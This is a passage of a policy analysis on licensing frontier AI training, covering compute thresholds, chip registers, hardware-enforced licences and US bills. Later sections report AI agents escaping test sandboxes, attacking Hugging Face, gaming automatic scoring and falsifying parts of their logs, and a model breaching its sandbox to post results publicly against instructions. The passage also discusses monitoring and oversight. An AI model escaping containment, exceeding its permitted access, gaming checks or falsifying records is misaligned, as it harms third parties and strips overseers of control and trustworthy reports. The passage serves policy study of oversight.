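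The low penalty may be enough to make companies file the registration form. A famous company such as OpenAI has little to gain (*g*) from leaving its name off a list, and its chance of getting caught (*p*) is close to certain, so even a small fine (*F*) could satisfy *p* × *F* > *g*. But suppose that concealing an incident instead of reporting it would save a company $100 million in lost sales. The EU's maximum fine would deter a calculating company that expected at least a one-in-six chance of paying it, while New York's maximum for a first violation would not deter the company even if punishment were certain.

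In the EU, any provider with turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with no revenue, faces a maximum fine of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. In New York, a start-up with no revenue and no rich affiliate would not have to register.

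## Proposals to license AI training

Companies in the EU, New York and China can start a large training run without permission. Several proposals would change that. The campaign group ControlAI wants to require developers to get a licence first, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose banning the largest runs by international agreement. Milder bills before the US Congress include one that would license the auditors of AI companies but not the companies.

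### Support for licences since 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea of licensing AI to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, soon published a framework that called for licensing advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published the same year by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommended safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator with powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

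Altman has since changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. Blumenthal and Hawley have changed their position less. Their 2025 bill would require government tests instead of licences, but officials would use the results to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. A licensing system would probably need an act of Congress, because President Trump's order of June 2026 forbids federal agencies from requiring a licence for AI products.

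*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually regulators could require approval before each run, and a company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needed. The United States was close to the first step when Belfield wrote, but Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025.

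### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes going straight to licensing. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent agency. The president would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a narrow majority. Fees from AI companies could pay for the agency, which would issue three kinds of licence:

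| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Submit plans for managing the risks, including how to shut down a dangerous system |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second | Track their hardware and verify their customers' identity |
| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Declare what the product is for and which sectors will use it |

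The compute licence would apply to sites with as few as 100 modern AI chips, each with a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. President Biden's 2023 order required reports only from clusters a thousand times as fast. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 100 chips would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI's limit therefore makes little sense as a way to find sites that could break the training rule alone, but it would make it harder to spread a run across many small sites.

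The agency would also enforce four prohibitions, even for models below the compute thresholds. Nobody could build an AI system that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, one whose developer could not make a robust safety case, one that escaped its designated environment, or one that improved or developed other AI systems. Read literally, the last prohibition would stop developers from using one model to generate training data for another, a practice common enough that the EU's AI Act counts the computation it uses.

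### A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Europe it would have to notify the Commission, and in New York it would not have to register at all. Under ControlAI's plan, it would first need to find a data centre with a compute licence. If it rented 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the speed assumed earlier, training would take:

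3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 87 days

The data centre would have to check who the start-up was and keep track of the chips. An official could then compare the data centre's records with the list of training licences and notice a customer that had rented enough chips for a large run without applying for permission.

The start-up would then apply for a training licence. It would describe the model's intended use, how it would manage the risks of developing and deploying the model, and how it would shut the system down. The regulator would have to decide whether the plan was good enough and whether the finished model was likely to have a prohibited capability. The second judgement is much harder because the model does not exist yet, whereas a British inspector who reads an application to operate on mice knows roughly what the operation will do to them. The regulator would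 therefore have to keep checking during training, which ControlAI intends the licence to allow.

ControlAI's proposal sets no deadline for the regulator to decide on an application. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10,000 chips cost $14.4 million a month, and the whole run would cost about $42 million. A three-month wait would roughly double the start-up's computing bill if it had already rented the chips and left them idle. It would more likely apply before renting them, or use them for smaller experiments while it waited.

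After training, each product built on the model would need an application licence. A company that wanted to use the model to summarise hospital records would declare that purpose. A second company with a similar product would get automatic approval, as long as its product was not significantly more capable. If either company later modified the model to recommend treatments as well, it would probably have to apply again. It might also need approval from the medical products regulator, since an AI licence would not replace each sector's own rules.

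ControlAI's plan would let an expert AI Security Board order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application, but it contains no procedure for revoking a licence, no right of appeal and no penalty for training without a licence. Congress would have to add all three. It could copy the US Select Agent Program, whose officials can suspend work with one pathogen or in one room without closing the laboratory. An AI regulator with similar powers could stop one training run and let the company's other work continue.

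Under ControlAI's proposal, a start-up could train a model using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for a licence that would apply regardless of the amount of computation. Companies would need one for work that creates even a small risk of producing a sentient AI system, one capable of experiences such as pain or pleasure, whether or not they intend to. To get it, they would have to sign up to a code of good practice that included openness about their work. The scheme would protect the AI system as well as people, much as Britain's licences protect laboratory animals. But it would be harder to enforce than a compute threshold, because scientists have no agreed test for sentience in a machine.

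### An international ban and a register of chips

MIRI, a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, would go much further. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there drafted an international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up's run would be 30 times the limit, and no safety plan could make it legal. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but monitored. The agreement would also require the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

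The rule on clusters exists because a ban on training runs is hard to enforce on its own. A run is temporary, and its developer may be the only one who knows about it, but an inspector can count the chips before, during and after the run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, states the principle that someone must control any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement.

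The figure of 16 chips looks extremely low, but a calculation suggests why it might be reasonable. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would reach the ban in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

A forbidden training run would therefore take about five years on an unregistered cluster. Ten such clusters could complete it in six months if the owner could connect them without losing much speed. The register is less useful for enforcing the lower limit, since 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days.

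New chips would be relatively easy to register because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip as it was made and track it to an approved data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to halt its production.

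Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Most of the other 4.5 million belonged to small companies and unknown owners. The register would start with what countries and companies declared. Inspectors would have to look for the rest, and smaller hidden sites are harder to find.

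Besides registration, Scher's plan would require owners to move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could check what the chips were doing. If inspectors could not verify that a group of chips was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. A government would be more likely to accept such intrusion if it already believed that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, since it would be hard to justify these controls for 17 chips at a university on any other ground.

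### Chips that check for a licence

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves enforced the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. All information going to or from the AI chip would pass through this *guarantee processor*, which could block a large computation unless the user had a valid licence.

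The licence would be a digital file that the regulator had signed with a secret cryptographic key. The guarantee processor could check the signature but not produce one, so a developer could not forge a licence. Processors in different chips would also exchange signed messages to add up how much computation the whole cluster had done. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold on each chip while exceeding it across 10,000 chips combined.

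The guarantee processor could also block its chip unless the owner installed a software update every few months. If someone smuggled a batch of chips out of a registered data centre, a government could withhold the next update and the chips would stop working. Cutting open the case would erase the secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

This would differ from any enforcement in embryo or pathogen research. Under the condition *p* × *F* > *g*, the regulator relies on offenders' fear of getting caught. A chip that will not run without a licence would also stop a developer who was sure of escaping punishment or did not care about it. He Jiankui could go ahead without permission because his equipment worked without a licence.

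The technology is not ready, however. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of it is possible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simple rules. The case would have to resist attack by a hostile government. It also would not apply to the millions of chips already in use.

The scheme is also politically difficult, because whoever controlled the updates could shut down a rival's data centres, and few countries would buy chips from another government on those terms. One proposal is to share control among a group of countries and let anyone inspect the design. The rules could also permanently guarantee the owner's right to run certain ordinary computations, which would limit what a government could threaten to turn off.

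### Two bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, would control a model's release instead of its training. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a covered model, even as a free download, unless they complied with the programme, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million.

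This would give the department some of a licensing authority's powers, but apparently not the most important one, the power to block a model that does badly in the tests. Release depends on the developer taking part, so full cooperation would probably be enough. The department would give the developer a report on the risks. Within 360 days it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering standards, certification and licensing. The most controversial clause requires it to propose options that could include nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely.

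The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Commerce Department license *independent verification organisations*, private auditors that judge whether a developer is doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. Developers would not need a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925.

The auditing rule would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Smaller companies would also have to register if they had spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million in that time. Their form would be almost identical to New York's, but the penalty for not filing would be ten times as high, at $10,000 a day.

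| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer's work | The Energy Department | Private auditors with a federal licence |
| When | Before release | At least every six months, including while a model is only in internal use |
| When the government can stop a model | If the developer does not take part in testing | If the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
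| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete or it stopped following its plan. It could also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

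Suppose an auditor found that a company could not reliably stop its model from helping with a cyberattack. The auditor would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether it was good enough. The company would also have to send the department a full account within 30 days of the report. But if it explained on time that it would not follow the auditor's advice, it might not have broken this part of the law. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, could sue if the company had violated the federal minimum standards or its own safety framework. The Commerce Department could not restrict the model until the danger was imminent.

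An auditor that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under a licensing system like ControlAI's, the developer instead has to persuade the regulator before it can start.

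Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that developed the idea of independent verification, supports the bill. It argues that licensed auditors could compete to find better tests, while a law that prescribed one method would soon be out of date. But an AI company would choose its own auditor, and only a few companies would be big enough to need one. An auditor that upset two or three of them could run out of clients. The risk of losing its licence would give it a reason to be strict. The risk of a lawsuit would add little to that, since injured people could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct.

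Fathom also wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before an emergency, and on 19 November 2026 Trahan outlined changes that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI, a practice ControlAI would ban. It would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July text would have overridden the main parts of New York's RAISE Act.

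The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. He had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of that month, and she might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither her bill nor Hawley and Blumenthal's appears to have become law. If Congress does not pass them before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

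Democrats will then control both chambers, and one of them, Representative Pramila Jayapal, has proposed something closer to a developer's licence. Her framework for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Congress would be an odd choice of licensing authority, because its members lack the time and training to judge a safety plan, and a company's lobbyists might influence the decision more than its engineers.

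### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

A licensing requirement could protect large companies from competition, because they can pay for lawyers and safety teams and withstand months of delay more easily than start-ups can. Smith, who thinks licensing could work, warns that overly complex rules might lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

Supporters reply that only those companies would need a licence anyway. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, with only a few companies able to attempt them. On that scale, the cost of an application would be a tiny fraction of the budget. This is true of the very largest runs, but each proposal sets its own threshold. At $2 an hour per chip, and with the same chip speed as before, runs at the various thresholds would cost:

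| Threshold | Who uses it | Computing cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI, for monitoring | About $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI, for its ban | About $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | ControlAI, for a training licence | About $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Both bills in Congress | About $139 million |

Belfield's reply does not work for ControlAI's threshold, because many start-ups can raise $14 million. It works better for the bills, and better still for the FRONTIER Act's auditing rule, which adds tests of revenue and spending. Belfield also assumes that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it still affects only a few systems.

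The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms allowed developers to build equally dangerous models with a quarter of the computation, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law before they could lower the threshold.

There is some evidence that large companies influence the rules. A journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape New York's and Illinois's AI laws before they passed, and that the industry would resist a similar federal law less. Those laws require disclosures and audits, not licences, and companies that know the technology can improve a badly drafted bill. Still, companies would have even more reason to try to influence a licensing authority, because it would make decisions about individual competitors. A fixed deadline for licensing decisions and published reasons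 for each refusal would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Open models

An *open model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, study and change it. Meta did this with Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under ControlAI's plan, Meta would have needed a training licence, and anyone developing an application with the model would have needed an application licence. The application licence would defeat much of the purpose of an open model, which is to let a student or a small company build on it without asking permission.

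Licensing also suits open models poorly because a regulator cannot recall them. If a regulator ordered Meta to shut down a dangerous model, thousands of people could still have copies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model, but would bind only those outsiders who knew about the order and were acting together with the developer. Someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it.

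Supporters of licensing think open models should be examined more carefully before release. If a company finds that a model on its own servers can help make a biological weapon, it can block those requests or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can do either. This argument is sound, but it justifies a test before publication more than a licence for every later use. A regulator could allow the training, check the finished model for the most serious dangers, and regulate people who download it only if they make it much more capable. The Risk Evaluation Act is closer to this approach than ControlAI's plan because it counts publishing the weights as a release.

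### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the government could not require a licence to export the source code of encryption software. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

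An AI company could argue that its code and weights deserve the same protection. The government would answer that people write source code for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. It would add that it wants to control what a model can do, not what anyone says. This answer supports licensing training better than it supports banning the release of weights, because a training licence regulates the use of thousands of machines, while a ban on publishing weights directly prevents someone from sharing information.

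A court would also look at the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that courts must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must prove its case. If judges applied the same test to AI, ControlAI's plan would be vulnerable as written because it has no deadline and no appeal. The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to survive because its orders expire, the Secretary must justify them, and companies can go to court. China's registration of chatbots would almost certainly fail in an American court because officials test what the chatbot says about politics.

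### Do regulators know enough?

A regulator needs staff who understand AI to make good decisions about it, but Smith points out that most of these people work in industry or universities. He suggests that an existing department could provide a base. The Commerce Department had experience testing models and controlling chip exports, and the Energy Department has supercomputers and experts on nuclear secrets. Fees from developers could help the government match AI companies' salaries. The FRONTIER Act reduces the need for expert government staff by letting private auditors do most of the technical work.

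The harder problem is that the tests are immature, which better pay would not solve. In 2024 Smith described the evaluation of AI systems as in its infancy and noted that leading developers still discovered new abilities and safety problems after release. A government expert would face the same uncertainty as one at OpenAI. A licence might even make matters worse if it gave the public false confidence in a model that nobody knew how to test.

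According to Biometric Update, Stanford University law professor Daniel Ho has cautioned that testing before release is important but not enough, and has urged lawmakers to combine it with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The Risk Evaluation Act has no permanent system for such reports, while the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A regulator could use these reports to tighten its conditions as it learned more. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a register before a licence for a similar reason.

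Regulators can sometimes make useful decisions even when they cannot predict what a model will do. They can check whether a company has secured its model weights, whether its staff can halt a training run, and whether it ran the tests it promised. Similarly, British inspectors noticed that an incubator in Kathy Niakan's laboratory had no lock without needing to know what OCT4 does in a human embryo.

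### Foreign competition

If the United States made its companies wait for a licence, Chinese companies could catch up or move ahead. This is the objection most likely to persuade an American president. The White House has warned that heavy regulation could weaken the country's position against China, and Trump's administration has opposed licences.

If American companies had to wait three months for a licence before each large training run, they would fall up to three months behind where they would otherwise have been, or less if they applied early. A refusal could set them back much further, but the regulator would presumably refuse only models it considered dangerous to Americans too.

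Supporters can also argue that a licence would help to protect the American lead. Belfield cites a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that rates AI companies' security from one to five. In 2024 no company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal employees from stealing a model. Protection against the most capable governments requires level five. A company that spends a year and $1 billion on a model gains no lead over a rival that copies the weights on the day training ends. A regulator that made good security a condition of the licence could prevent more harm to American competitiveness than the delay from licensing would cause.

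The government could slow its rivals as well by controlling the supply of chips, but its record on this is mixed. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, according to records described by Lau and colleagues. At the speed assumed earlier, Tencent's share could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in:

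10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 19 days

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200 chips to China. But Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole the department did not address until November 2026. A government that wanted to license its own developers without helping foreign ones would have to control exports more consistently.

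An international agreement would answer the objection about foreign competition more completely, because every country would accept the same limits. It would also be much harder to achieve. Each government would need to know that the others were not training models in secret, which would depend on whether inspectors could find the chips.

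## Would registration have caught unsanctioned AI work?

Officials already know about OpenAI, which would appear on any register of large AI developers. Yet in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model that had got round its restrictions. Registration faces a different problem with a developer that trains on chips it is not supposed to have, as a US official has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing.

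### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as *agents*, which take actions on a computer without a person choosing each step. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the open internet. The agents got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

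*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, and the third is from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. Each agent's instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness to break into its target, so the attack was unsanctioned even though the test itself was authorised.

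OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which people noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
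| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role to the public |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI had the earlier warnings but did not connect them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using one about six weeks before.

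After making the connection, OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut it down.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run was still on hold when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. OpenAI presents these pauses as its own decisions.

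### Incident reports

New York's register would have given officials OpenAI's address, the names of its owners and three people to contact. None of that would have helped before the attack, so any benefit would have had to come from an additional duty.

California's SB 53 already required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but an official from the governor's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

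Suppose that a broader law had covered each of OpenAI's early warnings. The deadline would then have mattered a great deal:

| Warning | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

The attack began on 11 July. Under the 15-day limit, only the May warning would have had to reach officials before then. Under New York's 72-hour limit, all three warnings would have arrived at least three days before the attack.

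However, a company can report only what its staff recognise as an incident. The May warning apparently never reached the people in charge of the July response. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought the test could continue, and an official reading a short report about the same alert might well have agreed.

A duty to stop looks like the rule most likely to have prevented the attack, because it would not have required an official to read a report and intervene within three days. The 2026 US policy on pathogen research requires scientists to stop immediately if their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and to report it within 24 hours. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have had to stop its hacking tests on 5 July and keep them stopped until someone outside the team approved a restart. Instead, the tests resumed two days later.

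### Conditions on internal testing

A licence could also have required better supervision of the tests. OpenAI had software that monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. The estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident. But even a weaker monitor might have picked up some of the 70,000 messages.

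OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company can relax these rules at any time. A regulator could prevent that by making the rules conditions of a licence, and could punish the company for running a test without them.

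Some safeguards would be harder to require. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But testers have to remove some protections to measure a model's full hacking ability, or they will underestimate what a criminal could do with a stolen copy. The regulator would have to decide which protections the laboratory could remove and what extra isolation it would need to compensate.

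A regulator also could not have foreseen every cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone writing licence conditions in 2025 would probably not have banned tasks that might be impossible. A general requirement to monitor agents and contain them seems more realistic.

### Inspectors inside the company

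A resident inspector, who works at the company but answers to the authority, could have seen the alerts of 27 June and 5 July as they arrived. The inspector might have asked whether agents had done anything similar before and found the team that had seen the message board in May. This would have helped only if the inspector had the power to keep the tests closed or could quickly reach someone who did.

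The independent investigation shows how difficult inspection would be. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records, so an inspector could not assume that the company's logs were accurate.

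OpenAI had invited the investigators and set the terms of their work. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from deletions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question, which an inspector with a legal right to documents could have asked the company.

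METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigations would be too slow to stop an attack but could help an authority decide when a company may resume testing.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from a first message on 12 May to an attack two months later. The shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but saw no need to.

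### A model used only inside OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI published a post about another unreleased model, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Outsiders already knew about the model because the company had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. They did not know that OpenAI had later paused its use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on the public website GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. The publication therefore could not be undone, although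 the information in this case was harmless.

OpenAI paused access, created tests based on the failures and built a system that monitors a whole sequence of actions. It had restored limited access several weeks before it published the post. If it had obeyed each of the following duties, officials would have learned of the model at different times:

| Duty | When officials would first have learned of the model |
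|---|---|
| Report planned training every quarter, as the US proposed in 2024 | Probably months before training, if the run was above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Notify the EU of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, if the duty covers internal models |
| Notify an authority before internal use | Before staff began using the model |
| Register or obtain approval before public release | Not by 20 July, because OpenAI had not released it |
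| Register the company | Never from the entry itself |
| Send New York a quarterly summary of internal risks | By 30 July, if internal use began between April and June |

OpenAI's post gives no figure for the model's training computation, so it is unclear whether either threshold would have applied. New York's duties had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 already required similar quarterly summaries, but these are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether one mentioned this model.

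A report on planned training would have given the earliest warning but the least useful one, because nobody could have described the model's behaviour before it existed. A filing at the start of internal use would have been better timed, but it might have wrongly reassured officials, because OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed the problems. Staff found them only by using the model. Officials would therefore have needed reports during internal use as well as notice before it began.

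The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is an even harder case. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning in May and June, and only a small number of staff used it. The company never planned to release it, so a duty triggered by release would not have applied. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold that covered one would probably have covered the other. But if OpenAI had built it by further training an existing model, the company might have argued that it was not a new model and needed no new entry.

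A list of every version would also be hard to maintain. OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last running version of the research model and its relatives, even though it had a strong reason to look. A register that depends on the company's own inventory would miss any version the inventory missed.

### An allegation about restricted chips

In February 2026, Reuters reported that an unnamed senior US official had accused DeepSeek of training its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow companies to sell to China. The official did not say how the government got this information, and no court or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed the allegation.

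Even if the claim is true, the offence would concern how DeepSeek obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not need permission to train the model in China, where companies register when they offer a service to the public. An American register of developers would not normally cover a Chinese company training in China. If one did, the company would be unlikely to list hardware that could expose its supplier to prosecution.

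A register of chips would have been more useful. It could show which company last held each chip and where the chip was supposed to be kept. An inspector who found chips missing from that address would know which company to question. The authority might then stop further sales to that company, but the missing chips could already be in use.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export rules by themselves give officials no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale. Officials therefore depend on other evidence, such as inspections or reports from suppliers. Whoever accused DeepSeek presumably had some such evidence, but the public cannot judge how strong it was without seeing it.

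### Finding computers that nobody registered

Ansari finds the same weakness in the rules for developers. The EU and the United States have both set compute thresholds, but neither has an independent technical way to check the totals companies report. An authority that wants to find unregistered training must look for the chips or for the people who work with them.

Sales records can show who bought chips more easily than where the chips are. Epoch AI researchers have traced most of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners, but they have located the buildings that hold only about 15 percent of them, or 3 million chips. That count covers only large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China, without naming the companies that hold them. They expect that further work could reduce the number of unexplained chips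 worldwide to about a million. One percent of those in one place would be enough for a very large training run.

*Satellite images* can help to find such a site because chips produce heat, and a large data centre needs unusual cooling equipment. Analysts can examine the images without the other country's cooperation. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

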